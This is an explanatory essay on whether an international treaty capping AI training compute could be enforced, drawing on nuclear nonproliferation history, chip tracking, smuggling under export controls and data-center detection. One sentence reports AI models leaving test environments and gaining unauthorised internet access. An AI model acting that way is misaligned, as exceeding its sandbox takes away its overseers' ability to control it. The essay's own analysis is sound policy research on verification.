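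AI Frontiers gives two reasons to doubt that this apparently excellent basis for a cartel would last. China has strong incentives to learn to make such chips itself, and may eventually succeed. Developers can also improve their models without better hardware by finding more efficient methods, and knowledge of those methods can spread without limit.

The argument about manufacturing is the weaker of the two. AI Frontiers contrasts chips with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but uranium ore is fairly common, and plutonium is made in reactors. Most states lack the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, so the fair comparison is between enrichment plants and chip factories. The most advanced chip factories are at least as concentrated as enrichment plants. Other countries may eventually build advanced chip factories, but they have built enrichment plants too.

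The argument that better training methods would weaken limits on chips is harder to answer. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, however clever its design, but a better training method lets a developer get the same result from fewer chips. A government that controlled every advanced chip would still not fully control the training it wanted to prevent.

AI Frontiers also argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all-or-nothing, since even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Klyman and Piliero likewise note that AI's advantages do not level off. A state already using the best AI the treaty allows would always have something to gain by slightly exceeding the treaty's limits.

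AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception, because its creator could gain a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. The disagreement is partly about what needs controlling. AI Frontiers focuses mostly on AI that is already spreading, and notes that freely available models only slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. A treaty against superintelligence could let all those models spread and still achieve its purpose. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has little reason to want such a treaty. AI Frontiers prefers to build on bodies that already set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

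### Civil and military uses

Klyman and Piliero concede that AI, like the bomb, depends on finite physical inputs, but they see the decisive difference as whether peaceful work can be separated from military work. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so a supplier can offer it fuel on condition that it does neither. To prevent proliferation, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. A supplier can't set such a condition for AI, because a system that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

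Uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction can both serve peaceful purposes as well as make material for bombs. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium for civilian use. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also go on to make weapons material, which is why the discovery of Natanz caused such alarm. Still, an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. No comparable measurement would show whether a general AI model is for peaceful use.

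A training treaty avoids much of this problem because it limits the size of a run whatever the developer intends to do with the model. But it forbids useful systems along with dangerous ones, which makes it more costly to obey and so adds to the economic argument. This does not make a violation harder to detect unless the treaty includes exemptions like those in MIRI's draft. Officials would then have to make sure that a supposedly medical model was not also a powerful general one.

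Klyman and Piliero's own reasoning gives some support to control at the training stage. They accept that governments can limit who has the chips to build the most advanced models, and argue that stopping misuse after a model exists is nearly impossible. If so, the time to intervene is before training. Still, they recommend focusing on rules of behaviour, such as those in the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting either navy's ships. They suggest adapting the agreement's advance-warning requirement so that states would announce large training runs.

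### A flattering view of nuclear history

In a September 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian translation, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that people who cite the nuclear regime as a model credit it with successes that had other causes.

South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early nuclear weapons programmes under intense pressure from the United States, which promised protection and access to markets and threatened to withdraw military support. Libya gave up its programme after long pressure from the United States and Britain. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil ended theirs after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined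 enough to withstand outside pressure.

Panda and LaRoche also credit Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. That overstates the strikes' effect in Iraq, where secret enrichment work came to light in 1991.

This history is a reason to expect less of any treaty, but it does not show that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce. If inspections and treaty obligations did less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than people suppose, an AI treaty would need less success to match the nuclear treaties. But it would need an equivalent of American pressure, and the United States would be one of the countries it had to restrain.

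Panda and LaRoche give separate reasons for thinking AI is harder to govern. According to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of their essay, inspectors can track nuclear material more easily than the components of AI, and a model, unlike a bomb, can be copied and adapted. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and they see the same priority in the nuclear case.

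Panda and LaRoche also point out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. When governments negotiated the nuclear treaties, everyone had seen what the weapons could do. AI companies have recently disclosed that their models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but Panda and LaRoche doubt that these incidents, which have not caused large-scale damage, will produce lasting political pressure. The October poll shows that the public can become uneasy without a catastrophe, but not whether people would stay uneasy for the decades that a treaty might have to last.

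### Which objections depend on each other

Incentives, the choice of a threshold and monitoring are logically separate problems. Even if inspectors could detect every forbidden training run, governments and companies might still want to carry them out, and the threshold might still be in the wrong place. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the United States and China could already verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, and that only the political will is missing. If that is correct, it answers DAL's fifth difference but not the other five. Nuclear history offers some support for treating politics as a separate problem, since Panda and McKeon conclude that politics has obstructed thorough verification more than technical limits have.

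The need to restrain private companies and the prospect of wealthy domestic opponents both follow mainly from AI's economic value, so evidence that forbidden models would earn little would weaken both objections. If governments could track advanced chips, that would answer much of the claim that AI has no excludable input, though not the part about better training methods. Panda and LaRoche's account of nuclear history does not depend on any fact about AI, so it would hold even if chips turned out to be easier to track than uranium.

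DAL could therefore be wrong on some points and still show that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce. Showing that the treaty would be unworkable is more demanding, and counting objections is not enough, because a treaty might survive several moderate difficulties but fail because of a single severe one.

*Proving the Negative* argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Closer inspection would make cheating harder, but it would also reveal more about how companies and armies use their computers, giving them another reason to oppose the treaty.

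## The case that it could be enforced for long enough

The first person to reply to DAL accepted that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce and that a total ban makes cheating more rewarding, but still thought the treaty could work.

The argument starts from the claim that governments have not tried very hard to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, compared with other things they take seriously. If so, enforcement could work better than it has for nuclear weapons. With more effort, governments could overcome the obstacles DAL describes, at least for a while. The respondent thinks that would be enough, because a treaty only has to buy time. Scher says researchers may need years to learn how to build advanced AI safely, and he estimates that they would have only a couple of months under a plan in which American companies race ahead of China.

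The conclusion depends on two claims, that the treaty can be enforced for a limited time and that this would be long enough. If both are true, the treaty works, however hard governments have tried to control nuclear weapons. The claim about past effort matters only as evidence that the obstacles to enforcement can be overcome. If the nuclear regime turned out to be the best the world could manage, the respondent would need other evidence, such as the small number of factories that make advanced chips.

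On this argument, an AI treaty could be weaker than the nuclear treaties and still last long enough. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of failing in any given year. It then has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. A treaty with half that annual risk has about a 60% chance of lasting twenty years, the same as the weaker treaty's chance of lasting ten. DAL's objections suggest a higher annual risk for an AI treaty, but they do not show that the risk is too high for the time needed.

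Nobody knows how long a treaty would need to last, and the case weakens quickly as the period grows. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is open to restricting access to dangerous models as part of a broader strategy, but she thinks nonproliferation is the wrong main approach, especially over more than a couple of years. She is writing about preventing criminals and terrorists from misusing AI, which is a different policy from banning the building of superintelligence. Still, if safety research needed twenty years, a treaty that lasted five would only postpone the danger.

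### Answers to DAL's objections

DAL argued that the NPT worked because it asked the great powers to give up nothing important. The respondent answers that the great powers share an interest in avoiding superintelligence because they want to survive. Even a government that planned to cheat would want every other country to comply, which the respondent considers about as much common interest as one could hope for in the nuclear case.

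A government that wants others to comply has a reason to watch its rivals and report violations, which helps enforcement, but this does not give it a reason to comply itself. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Both therefore cheat, even though each wants the other to cooperate.

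The respondent's point about survival is stronger, because it changes what a cheater can expect. Suppose a government considers building superintelligence in secret while everyone else complies. It believes that it will lose control of the system with probability q and suffer a loss L, and that otherwise it will make a gain G. Leaving aside the risk of getting caught, cheating pays only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

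If the government considers losing control ten times as bad as the gain from cheating is good, it will cheat only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Self-interest would therefore lead a government to comply if it took the danger seriously, but not if it trusted its engineers to keep control. Its choice would also depend on what it expected others to do, because its own restraint would no longer protect it if a rival was already cheating.

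On economic value, the respondent argues that if building advanced AI is illegal, anyone who uses it in business has to do so secretly. A company could hardly advertise a forbidden model to millions of customers. This answers DAL's worry about ordinary companies fairly well, though a firm could still use a model in secret, for instance to trade shares. It does not answer the worry about governments well, because they would mainly want strategic power. The respondent admits this, and adds that a government might break the treaty because it believed it could build a safe system and knew what was best for the world. If the system did prove safe, other countries might not bother to punish the violation.

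DAL also objected that nobody knows how much training is dangerous. The respondent replies that negotiators can choose an arbitrary cap, since a legal limit need not mark the exact point of danger. The nuclear regime already uses a disputed number. Critics of the IAEA's significant quantities think that a bomb could need only a half to an eighth as much material. But the uncertainty for AI may be much wider, spanning several powers of ten. Negotiators could leave a wide margin, though this would ban more harmless work. The respondent accepts that the danger point may move, and that researchers would have to use a pause "wisely and fast".

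The respondent thinks some parts of monitoring would be harder than in the nuclear case and others easier. A hall of centrifuges is easier to hide than one of the giant data centers in OpenAI's Stargate programme, but a single rack of servers is easier to hide than either. Neutral inspectors might reduce the mistrust between rivals, and the respondent hopes cryptographers will find ways to verify what chips are doing without revealing much else.

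### What nuclear verification has achieved

The respondent offered little evidence that the obstacles could be overcome. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) provides some, and compares three families of nuclear agreement. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

| Agreements | Strongest verification system in wide use | Known record of that system |
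|---|---|---|
| The NPT and five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Inspectors found undeclared activities in Iran; hardly any other tests |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on missiles, bombers and warheads | Exchanges of data, on-site inspections and satellites | One allegation of a serious secret violation, which the United States made against Russia |
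| Four nuclear test bans | About 300 sensor stations around the world | The stations detected all six North Korean tests |

Baker found no known major failure in any of these three systems, though weaker predecessors did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that the IAEA missed under its ordinary safeguards agreements. Seven non-nuclear members of the NPT have pursued nuclear weapons, but none acquired them while a member.

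This record is encouraging but rests on very few attempts to cheat. A system that caught only half of all violations would have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. Apart from Iran, Baker knows of no state that pursued nuclear weapons while the Additional Protocol applied to it. The protocol may have deterred cheating, or the states that accepted it may never have wanted to cheat. The Russian case is also ambiguous, because the United States made its accusation about five years after Russia began developing the forbidden missile. Baker tentatively judges this early enough, because five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

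Baker's conclusion about AI is narrower than the respondent's. It covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and it assumes that the chips themselves would help with verification, for example by keeping a record of their activity that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. Baker expects users to object that inspectors might steal secrets, that the system would cost too much, and that it would lack legal precedent. Baker argues that states overcame a similar or greater version of each problem in nuclear arms control. They told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles.

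The comparison holds only if governments make two preparations, which Baker calls "tall orders". One is to develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing private data or creating new openings for spies and saboteurs. In August 2025, Scher said research on this was still at an early stage, and warned that a government that physically holds its chips might tamper with them.

The other is to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that officials can extend when there is political will. Nuclear verification grew this way. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors, and later ones covered all of a state's declared facilities. The first American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites alone, and inspectors gained access to medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Officials improved the system quickly when they already had the legal power to do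 more, but progress took years and remains incomplete where every state had to ratify a new agreement, as with the Additional Protocol.

Baker's history shows that nuclear verification took decades to mature, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI treaty to work at once. MIRI's draft allows only 120 days for registering and moving chips. Governments had time to strengthen the IAEA after they discovered Iraq's secret programme because Iraq had not finished a bomb. If a secret AI project succeeded before inspectors learned of it, governments might get no chance to improve verification.

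### How well the precedents fit

Scher lists several ways past treaties differ from the one he wants. He draws on the nuclear treaties, the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phased out ozone-damaging gases called CFCs.

DAL and other critics also raise some of the differences Scher lists, such as the role of private companies and the overlap between useful and dangerous AI. He adds that nearly everyone regards nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as dangerous, which is not yet true of AI. More money is also at stake. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. That ratio of 400 to 1 means little, because it compares an industry's sales with a company's market value. Scher roughly guesses that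 the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was.

The remaining difference he describes favours a treaty. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers along with everyone else. This repeats the respondent's argument from survival, which only influences governments that believe it.

Scher uses the precedents to answer people who dismiss an AI treaty as absurd, by showing that governments have already done similar things. He doesn't claim they show that a treaty would be easy. Hatz found that writers often use the nuclear comparison this way. In the works she reviewed, they used nuclear history to open ambitious proposals to discussion and to learn from failures, and neither use requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. But a precedent can make an idea worth discussing without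 showing that it would work.

Scher considers three parts of his plan particularly weak. The first two are finding small data centers and checking that nobody is doing forbidden research. He hopes the research ban is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and a count that included chip companies might reach 100,000. The third is timing, because if governments wait until AI systems do most AI research themselves, keeping track of human researchers will no longer be enough. A long negotiation would also give governments time to set aside chips for secret projects. The treaty could therefore lose much of its value before it took effect.

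### Can international law restrain AI?

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that only law could prevent human extinction by AI. A LessWrong contributor disagreed, arguing that international law could not do this because powerful states ignore treaties whenever they want to. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its sovereignty from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and no outside army intervened.

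People who replied pointed out that Western countries did send Ukraine a lot of military aid, and that hardly anyone saw the war as a threat to all of humanity. The Ukrainian case shows that states may not respond forcefully to a violation by a nuclear power, even when it can be detected without inspectors. The critic also cited North Korea, and one person replied that it first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after joining the NPT. That interval alone does not show how much of the delay the treaty caused.

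The critic thinks that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably be a disaster for everyone, whoever built it. But governments act on what they believe, and many believe that the first country to build one would win decisively. In the earlier formula, this means leaders put q too low. The critic doesn't expect a scientific consensus to form in time to correct them. One person replied that governments can reach a political consensus without a scientific one. Another said that beliefs could change quickly if AI caused mass unemployment. Both are plausible, but neither is evidence that leaders will change their minds.

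The critic's most serious objection is that a flawed treaty would be worse than none, because cautious companies would stop while authoritarian governments continued in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people until the early 1990s. That convention has no inspection system, so the case shows the danger of unverified bans more than the weakness of verified treaties. One reply argued that large amounts of compute would be traceable, but conceded that a state might find methods that needed much less.

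Other participants compared treaties with domestic law, which still has force even though police enforce it unevenly. On this view, a treaty's force depends on the threat behind it. Several doubted that the United States would ever sign one, since its government and leading AI companies had already chosen to race to develop AI.

One participant argued that governance options look weak because few people have worked on them, and estimated that AI policy and advocacy had received between a fiftieth and a tenth as much money as technical safety research. The reply to DAL makes a similar claim about effort. The participant gave no source for the estimate, and funders might have spent little on governance because they thought it was hopeless. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much additional funding would achieve.

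## Can AI chips be found and counted as fissile material can?

Whether chips are easier to hide than centrifuges depends on how many chips a violator would need and whether anyone could find a facility large enough to hold them.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that developers get 35% of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

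10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^19) ≈ 33,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. About 330 H100s could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in 100 days, or about 33,000 chip-days. Scher and colleagues use assumptions more favourable to the developer, under which the run takes about 11,700 chip-days, or roughly 120 chips for 100 days. The ranges below run from their assumptions to the slower ones behind the 330-chip figure.

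| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 120–330 | 32–91 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,200–3,300 | 320–910 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,000–33,000 | 3,200–9,100 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 120,000–330,000 | 32,000–91,000 |

At the slower rate, a data center with 10,000 H100s would reach about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, thirty times MIRI's ceiling.

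### How the two materials differ

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Enrichment plants and reactors in a limited number of countries | A handful of factories, nearly all of which depend on the same suppliers |
| Form | Fuel assemblies, but also gas, liquid and powder | Separate items with serial numbers |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 120 to 330 H100s for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP |
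| Trace | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth | Heat and electricity use, and only while the chips are running |
| Usual owners | Governments, power companies and research centres | Technology companies, cloud providers, universities and many smaller firms |

Chips are easier to track than fissile material at the point of production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, lists bottlenecks besides ASML's chip-making machines and TSMC's factories. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use.

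With so few factories, inspectors could follow each new chip from manufacture to installation, and governments could halt production if the tracking broke down. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. By contrast, Iraq and Iran both built uranium enrichment sites without telling the IAEA. The main complication is that China makes some AI chips of its own, so monitors would need access to its factories too. MIRI's draft would stop production at any factory they could not monitor.

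Chips are also easier to count. At a plutonium plant the size of Rokkasho, measurement error alone could hide dozens of significant quantities, whereas chips can be counted one by one. Suppose a data center has registered 100,000 H100s and its owner has replaced 330 of them with dummies. The chance that a random sample of n chips misses every dummy is roughly (1 − n/100,000)^330. Inspectors would have to test only about 700 chips, less than 1% of the total, for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. In the earlier example of a store with 1,000 spent fuel assemblies, they had to test 684 for the same chance. They can test a smaller share of the chips because a forbidden run needs hundreds of them, while two assemblies hold enough plutonium for a bomb.

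This calculation assumes that the register is accurate and that an inspector can tell a working H100 from a dummy. Operators also replace chips that fail, which gives them an innocent explanation for missing chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore require 14 days' notice of any transfer and count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

Inspectors inside a building can detect fissile material more easily than chips, because a few particles can reveal past nuclear work even after the operator has removed the equipment. Chips leave no such residue, and a chip that is switched off gives off no heat. The difference is smaller from a distance, because satellites cannot show what the computers inside a warehouse are doing or what is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

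The largest disadvantage of chips is that millions would already be in use when an AI treaty began, most of them held by buyers who never had to tell inspectors where they put them.

### Where the existing chips are

Most public data on AI chip numbers comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That total appears to be in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

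Epoch AI has identified the data centers that hold about 15% of this stock and the companies that own 78% of it, or 15.7 million chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to other owners. These chips are not all missing, since the Chinese figure covers chips sold to companies based there and the other owners include smaller firms whose names are known. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

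One can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its ownership estimates mainly on the revenue that chip companies report, along with information from analysts and the press. A chip company records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for someone else.

The 15% figure understates what governments could find. Epoch AI's database of data centers covered only 13 large sites at launch, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites mostly through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then study them with satellite images and building permits. A government could order the owners to declare their chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,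 so honest declarations from those five companies would account for most of it. The United States would also have legal authority over much of the hardware, because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The rest are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports an error, found in April, that had overstated the chips of unnamed owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, some 5% of the world total, because Oracle's chips had not been subtracted properly. Inspectors with access to confidential sales records should do better than a small institute working from public ones. But an error of that size equals the chips in ten data centers with 100,000 each, and a million H100s could carry out about 3,000 training runs of 10^24 FLOP at the same time.

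A treaty that tracked only new AI chips would cover most of the world's compute within a few years, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Scher and colleagues argue that the older chips would still matter because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. They are right as long as the forbidden training run stays the same size. A million missing chips could still carry out that run if factories made another hundred million under supervision. Rapid growth also makes a treaty harder to enforce the longer it is delayed, since inspectors may have to look for every chip sold before it takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone.

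### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that chips in monitored facilities aren't used for forbidden training, that all new chips go to monitored facilities, and that no existing chips remain hidden. For each task, they examine how small a facility can become before enforcement methods stop working. They call this size the enforcement breaking point.

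Finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips involved shrinks. If inspectors are unsure what a monitored data center is doing, the operator can switch it off. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production. Both remedies work as well for a few chips as for many, because they apply to chips that inspectors already know about. There is no equivalent remedy for a facility that nobody has found, and smaller facilities are harder to find because they are less conspicuous and there are many more ordinary buildings of the same size.

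The study may understate the difficulty of the two easier tasks. A data center can be switched off only if its owner or government cooperates, and the study does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and consumer graphics chips. Its ranking of the three tasks still seems sound, because those difficulties would also make hidden chips harder to find.

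Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on finding hidden chips, because progress there may be harder to achieve. If all new chips were controlled, inspectors would have to search each country for hidden capacity only once, when it joined.

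### How small a data center can be found from outside?

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling equipment with Scher and colleagues' proposed timetable for registering clusters.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions | When MIRI expects to have registered it |
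|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with its own substation | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 117 days | Day 100 |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection breaks down below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is conspicuous, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

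The figure comes from a single piece of open research, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centers in satellite images. In its test, the program identified every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. Because those four were so few and ranged only from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, the test does not show precisely where detection fails. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but searching a whole country for a data center is harder than recognising one in a picture.

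Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI chips. A data center draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A power company would notice the demand from 10,000 chips but could not tell from it what the power was for. The demand from 100 chips resembles that of many ordinary businesses. Outsiders would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

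These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this is the least certain part of their analysis.

Satellites therefore cannot verify a ban at 10^24 FLOP. The 330 chips needed to break it in 100 days would draw about a third of a megawatt, one thirtieth of what satellites can reliably detect. Even an unconcealed facility just below 10 MW could pass 10^26 FLOP in a year. Satellites alone could verify only a much higher limit, such as the 10^27 FLOP in two of the other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, because a run of that size within a year would take at least 32,000 H100s. But that limit would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI considers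 prudent.

Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They do not expect satellites to find small sites, so for those they would rely on sales records, inspections, undercover operations and informants. They set their timetable so that most clusters would be registered at about the time an undeclared one could first finish a forbidden training run. The very largest could finish within hours, but their locations are already known. The timetable allows up to two years to register clusters of 16 chips, although the draft treaty itself gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above that size.

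*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, while hidden buildings are hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run across several sites, so a search for large buildings could miss a run split among small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds that data centers contain many specialised parts besides chips, and that those suppliers' records could also point to a hidden site. Inspectors could check building plans for concealed rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

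If satellites cannot find a few hundred chips, enforcing a low limit depends on records of where the chips go. The United States has been trying to keep such records since 2022.

### Export controls as a trial

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had probably moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

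The estimate combines two methods. For the first, researchers added up the chips in criminal cases and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the quantity each was likely to sell. The two methods gave middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

Both results depend heavily on guesswork. The first assumes that investigators discover about a quarter of all smuggling. Epoch AI based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%.

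Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a study by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counted 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the sellers' claims were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

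The largest prosecution involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In 2026 the Department of Justice charged three men linked to the company, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. No court had ruled on the charges when Epoch AI made its estimate. If they are true, chips could have been running in China for many months before the case became public, though officials had stopped some shipments earlier. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within one month.

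On-site inspections did not prevent the alleged scheme. According to the indictment, the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Inspectors could guard against this by checking that the equipment runs, and the sampling calculation above depends on such a check.

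Inspectors could count AI chips by comparing a company's imports with the chips found at its sites, much as nuclear inspectors calculate a material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. The discrepancy does not prove diversion, and Epoch AI allows that possibly none of the missing chips went to China.

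Smaller cases would matter just as much under a low ceiling on training compute. An estimated 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China in one case that ended in a plea deal. On the slower assumptions, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks.

An AI treaty might do considerably better than these controls, partly because China would have to pursue its own dealers, who can now sell the restricted chips legally. The American agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is also short of money and modern technology. It has records of what companies shipped, but the rules usually do not require buyers to keep an inventory of what they still have, the record an IAEA inspector would start with. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS already requires data centers in one special licensing programme to keep such inventories and report twice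 a year, and could extend the requirement to others.

Smuggling remains a serious problem for a treaty because the smuggled chips would be hidden from the day the treaty took effect. They could be counted only if their owners admitted to having them or the Chinese government found them.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways to check on exported chips that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They rate shipping documents as a weak check on location, because people can forge them, and video inspections as moderately effective. They give their highest rating to in-person visits, surprise requests that a buyer return a particular chip, and a method based on the speed of light.

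In this last method, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position, usually well enough to show which country it is in.

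The method is cheap and does not require anyone to enter a building. It does not work while chips are in transit or storage, and it depends on a secret key in each chip that proves which chip is responding. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting that key as the main security problem.

Location checks for AI chips have begun to move from proposals to products and bills. Avellar and Grunewald cite location software that Nvidia presented in December 2025 and the Chip Security Act, a bill that a US House committee approved in March 2026.

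How much a treaty could rely on these checks depends on who is cheating. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which a check can do even if it can be defeated. Scher and colleagues also consider governments, and doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state. Chips already in use would need new software before they could be checked, and their owners could decline to install it. A government could require installation on every chip on its register, but that would not cover chips it had failed to find.

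## Can inspectors check a data center without learning its secrets?

Once a data center is on the register, inspectors still have to find out what its chips are doing. DAL predicted that governments would refuse to allow this. Its example was a data center that does American intelligence work, which the United States would be very unlikely to open to foreign inspectors.

### Why states refuse inspectors

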